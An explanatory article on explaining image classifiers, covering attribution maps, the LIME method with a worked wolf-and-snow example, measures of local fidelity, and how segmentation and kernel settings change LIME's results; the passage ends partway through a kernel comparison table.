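# Explaining image classifiers: LIME, attribution maps and the DARPA explainable AI programme

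## Image classifiers and the idea of explaining one prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "Labrador" and "acoustic guitar" for photographs or "pneumonia" for chest X-rays. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which consist of millions of numbers learned from labelled examples. Several methods try to explain what such a network does with one picture, usually by marking the parts that raised or lowered a score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best known of these methods, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single image. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

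### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number lies between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high therefore consists of 150,528 numbers, and no single number represents a feature such as an ear or a fretboard.

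A convolutional neural network turns this list into class scores through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes one with eight layers, the first of which has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 147 weights, one for each of three colours at every pixel in a 7-by-7 patch. The network slides the filter across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and rescales the results across filters. This produces a feature map for each filter, a 55-by-55 grid of numbers that indicates where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

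The second layer's filters run over these 96 feature maps instead of over pixels, the third layer's filters run over the second layer's maps, and so on, so the patterns become larger and more specific. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses back to the pixels that had caused them. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire objects such as keyboards in layer 5. Some maps responded to something other than the object. The image patches that produced the strongest responses in one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

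After the fifth layer the network has 9,216 numbers left, and its last layers combine them all into one number per class. That number is the class score, $S_c$ for class $c$. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $k$ runs over all the classes. Because the classes share a denominator, a probability can rise while the score behind it stays put. Suppose three classes score 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.67, and if the second score falls to 0, the first probability rises to 0.79 although nothing has made the first class's own score higher. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with raw scores when they generated images to fit a class. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues define it, usually explains the probability. Two explanations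 of the same prediction can differ simply because they explain different numbers.

Many classifiers now use other architectures, such as vision transformers, but these also take pixel values as input and output one score per class, so the idea of explaining a class score still applies.

### Why the weights cannot serve as reasons

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Zeiler and Fergus repeated this over 1.3 million images for twelve days. The finished weights can be inspected, so it is fair to ask why they don't already count as an explanation.

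The weights of a simple enough classifier would explain its predictions. Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get the class score. The size of a weight is then the importance of its pixel in every image. In a deep network, the effect of changing a pixel can vary from one image to another. Where the network replaces a negative sum with zero, small changes to the values feeding that sum have no effect, and where it keeps only the largest of nine values, it discards the other eight. Which sums are negative and which values are largest depends on the rest of the image. A weight in the fourth layer also doesn't correspond to a single pixel, because it multiplies a number that already combines a large patch of pixels.

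Image classifiers are also hard to explain because of their size. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has 60 million parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that a single pixel in isolation gives no clue to a decision. By this reasoning, even a linear classifier over 150,528 pixel values would be hard to read. A usable explanation has to be far shorter than the model and use units larger than pixels, so it leaves out most of the model.

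### What an attribution map shows

An attribution map assigns each pixel or region of an image a number for its influence on one class score. Many papers call it a saliency map or a heatmap, and software commonly displays it as colours laid over the original image.

Each map is specific to a class as well as to an image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and each had its own map. The map for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard.

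Methods also differ in how they define "influence". Some measure how the score changes when a pixel is altered slightly, and others measure how it changes when a region is removed. Zeiler and Fergus took the second approach, moving a grey square across their test photographs. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the region causing it determined the label.

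These explanations only identify locations in the image. The grey square hides the shape of the muzzle and the texture and colour of the fur all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them the network used. Sometimes location doesn't help at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no selection of patches can represent it.

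A map also doesn't show whether the label is right. The fretboard map explains the mistaken label "electric guitar" but doesn't show that it is mistaken. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) state in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that their explanations concern the label the algorithm gave, however large its error. Their training data, handwritten twos and eights, included a dash that someone had accidentally labelled as a two. The method still produced a clear explanation for it, showing which strokes to add and remove to make it more like an eight.

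A map also covers only one image. The Pomeranian's face mattered in that photograph, but the score for a Pomeranian seen from behind would have to come from something else, and the first map doesn't show what.

### Four distinctions

An attribution map is a *local* explanation, which holds for a single input, whereas a *global* explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds from one network. Their saliency map ranks the pixels of a given photograph. For the global explanation, they started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the score for a chosen class, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image shows what the network associates with the class and is not based on any particular photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading one kind of explanation as the other, because a feature that matters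 across the data set may be irrelevant to a particular image, and vice versa.

A *post hoc* explanation is made after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. One example is a heatmap that separate software lays over an X-ray. In a model that is *interpretable by design*, the reasons for a prediction are steps in the calculation. A bird classifier of this kind might first score beak shape and wing colour, then work out the species from those scores alone. Mumuni and Mumuni classify most existing methods as post hoc. They note that a post hoc explanation may not reflect the real basis of the prediction, and that the constraints that make a model interpretable can reduce its accuracy.

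Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Some only query it. LIME, for example, greys out patches of a photograph and records the resulting scores, so it would work on a classifier that a company offers over the internet but keeps secret. Other methods need the model's internals. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues requires the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, which a program computes in a single backward pass using the network's weights. This is very fast, but only someone who has the network can do it.

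An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it describes what the model computes, and its *plausibility* is the degree to which it looks right to a person. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that highlights the grass is faithful but looks like a malfunction, while a map that neatly outlines the cow is plausible but false. Nothing short of a full description of the model can be completely faithful, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede, so they settle for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the image in question.

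Plausibility is easily confused with faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that the features Inception used in the guitar photograph are "quite natural to humans", and that such an explanation enhances trust. That is a judgement of plausibility (they measured faithfulness separately, on text classifiers). Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to coincide with the object, and entered their maps in an object-locating contest, where the correct object was missing from their five guesses in 46.4% of test images. The contest is a sound test of locating objects, but as a test of explanation it would penalise a faithful map of the cow classifier for highlighting the grass.

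### Before LIME

Researchers were trying to explain neural networks before the networks became successful with images. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that imitates a network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. TREPAN treats the network as a black box. It generates artificial cases, uses the network to label them, and chooses the questions that best reproduce those labels. The tree is a global surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the whole of a complex one.

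Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity as the share of test cases on which it agreed with the network. Across four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7%, for recognising stretches of DNA, to 95.9%, for congressional voting records. On heart disease it was 94.1%, so the tree disagreed with the network on about one patient in seventeen. The trees had at most 15 branching points, and in all four domains they were more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data. But the networks were tiny, with at most 40 hidden units and between 13 and 64 input features. Questions about single inputs would also be meaningless for images, where each input is something like the red value of one pixel rather than a feature of a patient's record that a doctor might understand.

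In a 2010 journal paper, Baehrens and colleagues asked which features mattered for a single case, rather than trying to describe the whole model. They used the gradient of the class probability at that point, which has one entry per feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. Their study of chemicals that may cause mutations best illustrates why local explanations are useful. An epoxide structure generally pushed their model towards "mutagenic", but in steroids it had almost no such effect, which agreed with what chemists already knew. A single ranking of features for all molecules would have hidden this exception. They also applied the method to 16-by-16-pixel images of digits. The digit classifier gave labels without probabilities, so they took the gradient from a second model that imitated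 it and disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits.

Both papers appeared before most image recognition became opaque. That change came with the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest with roughly 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2012 the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton failed to include the correct label in its five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a report on the contest, calls that year a turning point and records that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had once rejected a neural network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because the approach gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The objection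 had some force, although neural networks proved more accurate. Zeiler and Fergus, who worked with the new networks a year after the 2012 contest, complained that there was still "little insight" into how they achieved their performance and called this deeply unsatisfactory scientifically. Their grey square and the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues date from the same few weeks of late 2013.

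Maps of this kind have been easy to produce ever since, but they are harder to interpret. The number assigned to a region may be the effect of changing it slightly, the effect of removing it, or its weight in a fitted model. Looking at a map also cannot establish whether it accurately describes the classifier. Even an accurate map may not help its intended user judge the classifier better.

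## LIME: a simple model fitted around one image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives each region of an image a weight by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's scores for altered copies of that image. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) still counts it among the most prominent methods that work with any model, but lists fidelity and stability as problems.

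### The procedure

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Any standard segmentation algorithm can do this. The LIME software uses quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour and two for position) and groups the points around the areas where they are densest. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) got an average of about 60 patches per photograph with quickshift.

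Next, LIME draws random masks, which are lists with a one for each patch that stays and a zero for each patch that goes. Sixty patches allow more than a billion billion masks, so the program tries only a sample, by default 1,000. For each mask, it copies the photograph and paints over the patches marked zero. Ribeiro and colleagues paint them grey, whereas the software fills each patch with its own mean colour, and this choice can change the explanation. The classifier then scores every copy for the class in question. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes.

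The results form a table with one row per copy, one column per patch and a last column for the classifier's score. LIME fits a linear model to this table, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. It then shows the patches with the largest positive weights, usually five, and greys out the rest of the picture.

### The objective

In notation adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues, $x$ is the original image and $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to one class. An altered copy is $z$, and its mask is $z'$. The surrogate model $g$ comes from a family $G$ of models simple enough to read, such as short linear models. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the member of the family that minimises the sum of two terms:

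$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[ \mathcal{L}(g) + \Omega(g) \big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}(g)$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complex the surrogate is. For a linear surrogate, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, which means that the program adds up the weights $w_g$ of the patches still visible in the copy. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the sampled copies:

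$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \sum_{z} \pi(z) \, \big[ f(z) - g(z') \big]^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ is the locality kernel, which makes errors on distant copies matter less:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy, and $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel. The original has a weight of 1, a copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.

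The complexity term $\Omega(g)$ is zero if at most $K$ patches have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, so the simple model can use no more than $K$ patches. An exact solution would require comparing every possible set of $K$ patches. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose the patches with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty forces many weights to exactly zero, and then set the weights of the chosen patches by least squares. By default, the software uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights without eliminating any, and adds an intercept, a constant that belongs to no patch.

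In the LIME software, the surrogate is less local than the method's name suggests. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the software measures a copy's distance from the original only by how many patches it has lost. With the default width, a copy that has lost half its patches still gets a weight of 0.50. The software also keeps each patch with a probability of one half, so nearly all the copies of a 60-patch photograph retain between 22 and 38 patches. The surrogate therefore describes how the classifier responds to half-covered photographs, with hardly any evidence from near-copies of the original. The sampling in the 2016 paper spreads the copies more evenly because it first picks at random how many patches to keep.

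### Three patches, worked through

Suppose a photograph of a wolf has only three patches: snow ($S$), the animal ($A$) and trees ($T$). Each variable is 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when it is painted over. The classifier relies heavily on snow, like one that Ribeiro and colleagues trained as a deliberate bad example, and its wolf score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.2SA$$

Snow alone adds 0.6. The animal adds 0.2, but only if the snow is visible too. LIME has no access to this formula, only to the scores. With three patches there are just eight masks, so it can try them all:

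| Snow | Animal | Trees | Wolf score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from a least-squares fit in which all eight rows count equally. Since every combination occurs exactly once, the weight of a patch is the mean score of the rows that contain it minus the mean score of the rows that don't. For snow this is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, for the animal 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and for the trees 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The intercept is 0.05, which makes the surrogate's average prediction equal the average score of 0.45. The surrogate is therefore

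$$g = 0.05 + 0.7S + 0.1A$$

The surrogate predicts 0.85 for the whole photograph, where the classifier gives 0.9, and it is also off by 0.05 in every other row. A common measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The squared errors add up to 0.02, and the squared differences between the scores and their mean add up to 1.02, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.02/1.02 \approx 0.98$.

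By that measure the fit is excellent, and LIME has correctly found that snow matters most and trees don't matter. But the animal's weight of 0.1 is only an average, because a linear model has one weight for the animal whether or not the snow is visible. Uncovering the animal actually adds 0.2 when the snow is visible and nothing when the snow is hidden. The surrogate therefore wrongly predicts a higher wolf score for an animal without snow than for an empty picture. Because the fit loses the interaction term $0.2SA$, it doesn't show that the classifier never recognises a wolf off the snow, which someone deciding where to use the classifier would want to know.

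With the software's default width, the locality kernel gives a weight of 0.76 to a copy missing one patch, 0.24 to a copy missing two, and almost zero to the copy missing all three. This changes the fitted weights somewhat, to about 0.75 for snow and 0.15 for the animal, and the fit predicts 0.88 for the whole photograph. As the kernel narrows further, the fitted weights approach 0.8 and 0.2, the drops in score from covering only the snow or only the animal in the whole photograph.

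### What a weight means

In an April 2016 blog post titled *LIME*, LIME's inventors read a weight as how much the score falls when its feature is removed. A text classifier had given a message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This simple reading works where the features act independently. In the wolf example, it would give a score of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 after covering the snow, but the classifier's actual score is 0.1.

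Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the weight is in general. If the number of copies is large and all copies count equally, the weight of patch $j$ settles at

$$\beta_j = 2\left( \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \right)$$

Here $x$ is a randomly altered copy, $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ is the average score over all copies, and $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1]$ is the average over the copies that contain patch $j$. For snow this gives 2 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.7, as before. The weight is a patch's average effect on the score when the other patches are randomly present or absent.

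Garreau and Mardaoui then applied LIME to artificial detectors whose workings they knew. One kind returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one patch, LIME correctly gives that patch a weight of 1 and the others 0. If the shape extends over $p$ patches, each gets roughly $1/2^{p-1}$, so two patches get a half each and four get an eighth each, even if only a sliver of the shape falls into one of them. A cue that the segmentation cuts into many pieces can therefore look unimportant even when the classifier depends on it entirely. The term $0.2SA$ in the wolf example behaves like a detector spread over two patches, so LIME splits its 0.2 into 0.1 for the animal and 0.1 for the snow, which is how the snow's 0.6 became 0.7. They checked the formula by running LIME on a handwritten digit, and the weights were close to the predictions.

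LIME's highlighted picture can also fail to distinguish patches that can replace each other from patches that are both needed. Suppose one classifier gives a score of 1 if either of two patches is visible, and another does so only if both are. Covering one patch would leave the first classifier's score unchanged but reduce the second's to zero. Yet if LIME weights the perturbed images equally, it gives each patch a coefficient of 0.5 for both classifiers, with an $R^2$ of 0.67. Only the intercepts differ, and the highlighted picture doesn't show them.

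Something similar occurs in real networks. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, explained a photograph that a version of Inception labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important of its eleven patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second patch raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points, although the patch's weight suggested a gain of 30. Most of that weight presumably comes from copies in which the first patch was hidden.

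### Local fidelity in practice

All these readings depend on local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on altered versions of the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures it by $R^2$ and treats a value near 0 as a sign that the explanation is unreliable. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead uses the root mean squared error, which gives the typical error in the same units as the score, and computes it on 50,000 newly generated samples. In the wolf example this error is 0.05. It makes sense to look at both measures, because the error can be small even when $R^2$ is zero. This happens when the classifier's score hardly changes whichever parts of the image are covered.

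Real networks are much harder to imitate than the wolf formula. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) ran LIME on six networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, with up to 150 patches per image and 1,200 altered copies. The average $R^2$ ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 across the networks, so the surrogates missed roughly half of the variation in the scores. A LIME map shows the surrogate's weights, which are a poor guide to the network if the surrogate fits badly. The two researchers point out that simpler covering methods avoid this risk.

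Re Depaolini and Hasson also combined sixty trained networks into one model, which LIME's surrogates fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7. They compared the resulting maps with maps made by covering small squares one at a time and measuring the drop in the combined model's score. The correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and they concluded that LIME could not replace the slower method. Some disagreement was expected because the two methods cover regions of different shapes and fill them with different colours. Still, the result shows that an $R^2$ of 0.7 doesn't guarantee a map that other methods would reproduce.

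Part of the shortfall comes from using a linear model. Sokol and Flach replaced the linear surrogate with a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which patches are visible. A tree can represent interactions such as "the animal counts only if there is snow". They tested both on 100 ImageNet photographs, using every possible mask. For the most probable class, the weighted mean squared error was 0.034 with linear surrogates and 0.007 with trees, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.19 and 0.08 in the predicted probability. A tree with a separate endpoint for every mask would make no errors, but with ten patches it would need 1,024 endpoints and would just be the table of scores in another form.

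Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the sampled copies, and presenting that estimate with the explanation. This advice is easy to neglect because a photograph with a few highlighted patches doesn't show how good the fit is.

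### A guitar, a tennis ball and a frog

For the photograph of the dog with the acoustic guitar, LIME fitted a separate surrogate for each of Inception's top three classes, using at most ten patches in each. The published pictures show only the patches with positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues think the highlighted fretboard explains the mistaken label "electric guitar", because acoustic and electric guitars have very similar fretboards.

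The surrogate for "electric guitar" shows that the fretboard raised the score for that class, but not why electric beat acoustic. That depends on the difference between the two scores, and a patch that raised both equally would not help explain it. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. If both fits use the same copies of the image and keep all the patches, subtracting the acoustic weights from the electric ones therefore shows which patches favoured the wrong label, though LIME's usual display doesn't include this step.

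Showing only positive weights can hide the most important patch. Sokol and Flach used a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. The network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.56% and "golden retriever" 0.42%. For "golden retriever", LIME gave positive weights to the patches forming the dog's face and a relatively large negative weight to the ball. When they covered the ball, the probability of "golden retriever" rose to 98%. A picture showing only the positive patches would include the face but leave out the ball, which caused the low score.

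People also tend to supply their own explanation once they see the highlighted patches. In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's inventors, Inception correctly labels a picture of a tree frog holding a heart, with "pool table" and "balloon" as the next most probable classes. The inventors explain that the frog's eyes and hands look like billiard balls on a green background and that the heart looks like a red balloon. These resemblances are the inventors' interpretation, since LIME provided only the locations. One could test this interpretation by recolouring the background or changing the shape of the heart and seeing whether the scores fall.

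### Choosing explanations to represent a whole model

Anyone who wants to judge the classifier as a whole has to look at several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose them, which they call submodular pick. The user decides on a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. LIME explains a large collection of inputs and puts the sizes of the weights into a table $\mathcal{W}$, with a row for each input $i$ and a column for each feature $j$. For text, where the features are words, the importance of a feature over the whole collection is

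$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \mathcal{W}_{ij}}$$

A word with a weight of 1 in four documents has an importance of 2, while a word with that weight in a single document has an importance of 1. The algorithm looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ inputs with the highest coverage:

$$c(V, \mathcal{W}, I) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}_{[\exists i \in V : \mathcal{W}_{ij} > 0]} \, I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if at least one of the chosen explanations uses feature $j$, and zero otherwise. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation based on the same words adds nothing, and the chosen explanations tend to be varied.

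Finding the best set becomes impractical for large collections, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage most. A given input adds less coverage as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers of product reviews. They planted misleading features in the training data. The classifiers in each pair did equally well on data with the same misleading pattern, but their accuracy differed by at least five percentage points on data without it. The simulated users picked the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the explanations than when they were selected at random, particularly when the users saw only a few explanations. However, the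 simulated users could recognise the planted features without error, which real users may not be able to do.

The procedure doesn't carry over to images. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but the fourteenth patch of one photograph is unrelated to the fourteenth patch of another, so the algorithm can't treat snow in two pictures as the same cue. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by their colour histograms or similar properties, but they leave this to future work. With images, the person looking at the explanations has to notice any pattern across them.

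### The sepia photograph

LIME misses some cues even on a single image, such as the tint that the model uses to label sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's result in this case depends on the replacement colour.

If the program fills each removed patch with the patch's mean colour, every altered copy is still sepia. The classifier gives all the copies the same score, so every patch gets a weight of zero, and the user can see that the explanation has failed. If the program fills the patches with grey, each removal takes away some of the tint. Suppose the "retro" score is the proportion of the picture that is sepia. The score then falls in proportion to the area covered, a linear surrogate fits perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), and each patch gets a weight equal to its share of the picture. LIME would highlight the largest patches, perhaps a stretch of sky, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier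 associates skies with old photographs.

So a perfect fit doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Local fidelity measures whether the surrogate predicts the effect of covering patches, but not whether patches were the right units to use. *LIMEcraft* (2021) argues more generally that methods that hide parts of an image are prone to errors because they don't investigate which property of the hidden part mattered. Converting the whole photograph to neutral grey and scoring it again would show with a single query that the sepia model relies on the tint, but only someone who already suspected this would know to try it.

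### Testing LIME against known features

To test whether LIME identifies the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues built text classifiers for which those features were known. Using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, they trained two kinds of simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One was a decision tree, and the other was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. They limited both so that no prediction could depend on more than ten words. For each review in the test set, they then measured recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that appeared in LIME's explanation.

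LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which approximates the whole classifier before taking the gradient, had low recall. A third method removed one word at a time, always the most influential one left. It did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. LIME removes many words at once in random combinations, which probably explains its advantage there.

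This is good evidence that the algorithm works when the conditions suit it. Text classifiers of this kind suit it very well because the words LIME removes are the same features the classifier uses. Sokol and Flach note that one can delete a word from a text, whereas a patch of an image has to be replaced with something. Recall also doesn't penalise irrelevant words. LIME could list up to ten words per review, so if a prediction depended on only four, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%.

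Ribeiro and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on images, and it is hard to see how they could have with Inception, since nobody has a list of the features it uses. The closest counterpart is Garreau and Mardaoui's work with shape detectors, in which LIME found the right patches. Those detectors check a fixed set of pixels against a brightness threshold, which is far simpler than what a network does to recognise dogs.

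## How LIME's settings change its answer

LIME can produce different maps for the same photograph and classifier, depending on how it divides the image, how much weight it gives each altered copy of the image, and how many copies the classifier scores. Most users leave these settings at their defaults, and the finished map doesn't show them.

### Cutting up the image

LIME estimates one weight per patch, so the segmentation determines which parts of the image can have their own weight and how many weights LIME has to estimate from a given number of copies.

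*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tested several segmentations on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as letters, invoices and budgets. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 320,000 of the scans. They then ran LIME repeatedly on invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused, changing only the random masks between runs. They compared the runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs rank the patches identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

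Two of the segmentations used standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, both of which group pixels by colour and position. Others used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text, a plain grid, or a combination of the two.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC patches | 0.79 | 0.22 |
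| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and 4-by-4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes and 30-by-10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Much of the difference in repeatability probably comes from the number of regions. The 4-by-4 grid gave the most repeatable results, and its sixteen weights are easier to estimate than several hundred. The researchers also found that agreement fell as the number of regions rose. They attribute the advantage of the text boxes to their alignment with the structure of the page, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-by-4 grid cuts through lines of text. The text boxes also lost their advantage over SLIC when the researchers added a fine grid.

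Repeatability also doesn't guarantee a good fit. SLIC gave more consistent rankings than Quickshift, but its surrogates fitted the network less well. The $R^2$ values aren't strictly comparable, though, because each segmentation produces a different set of altered pages for fitting the surrogate.

More importantly, the text boxes exposed a spurious cue. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry printed identification codes specific to their category, and the study cites earlier work in which networks relied on such codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions. The researchers examined 60 images by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st.

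SLIC hid the code because a small piece of print tends to end up in the same patch as the paper around it, or to be split across several patches. Someone looking at the five highest-ranked patches would have missed it in most of these cases. But the comparison only includes images where the text boxes had ranked the code first, so it can't show how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. The text boxes also work well here because the cue is text. They wouldn't help isolate a stain or a scanner mark in the margin.

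Some researchers now find the regions in photographs with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. Knab and colleagues' method, DSEG-LIME, uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts. DSEG-LIME arranges the segments in a tree, so a segment for a whole animal might contain segments for its head and legs. The user chooses how fine the explanation should be.

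Segments that cover whole objects are easier for a person to name than an irregular patch of fur, but a classifier may not divide an image into the same objects as people do. If it relies on a watermark printed across a horse, and one segment covers the whole horse, LIME would attribute the prediction to the horse, and the explanation would look sensible. Running LIME with both coarse and fine segments partly guards against this.

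### What "local" means

Published accounts of LIME's default locality kernel differ enormously. Garreau and Mardaoui describe one based on cosine distance. If a copy has lost a share $t$ of its patches, its weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where the width $\nu$ is 0.25. A copy with half its patches missing is at a distance of $1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.29$, which is why it keeps a weight of 0.50.

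Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, also give the default width as 0.25 but use Euclidean distance. The squared Euclidean distance between a mask and the original is simply the number of patches removed, $m$, so the weight becomes

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, each missing patch multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-16}$, or roughly one ten-millionth. A copy missing ten of an image's 20 patches has a weight of $e^{-160}$, about $10^{-70}$.

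The lime package's documentation supports Garreau and Mardaoui. For images, it lists cosine as the default distance and 0.25 as the default width. The confusion is understandable, because the same page describes the kernel as a function of "euclidean distances", and Euclidean distance is the package's default for tables of data. The 2016 paper may have contributed too. *02 understanding lime*, a set of notes on that paper, quotes a passage in which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest L2 (Euclidean) distance for images. Knab and colleagues also give L2 as the standard in their 2025 survey.

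Smaller discrepancies occur as well. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, give the cosine kernel without the factor of two in the denominator. The document study used Euclidean distance with a width of 1, and its formula doesn't square the distance. For an image with 20 patches, the four formulas give these weights:

| Kernel | One patch missing | Ten patches missing |
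|---|---|---|
| Garreau and Mardaoui | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Rashid and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.25 |
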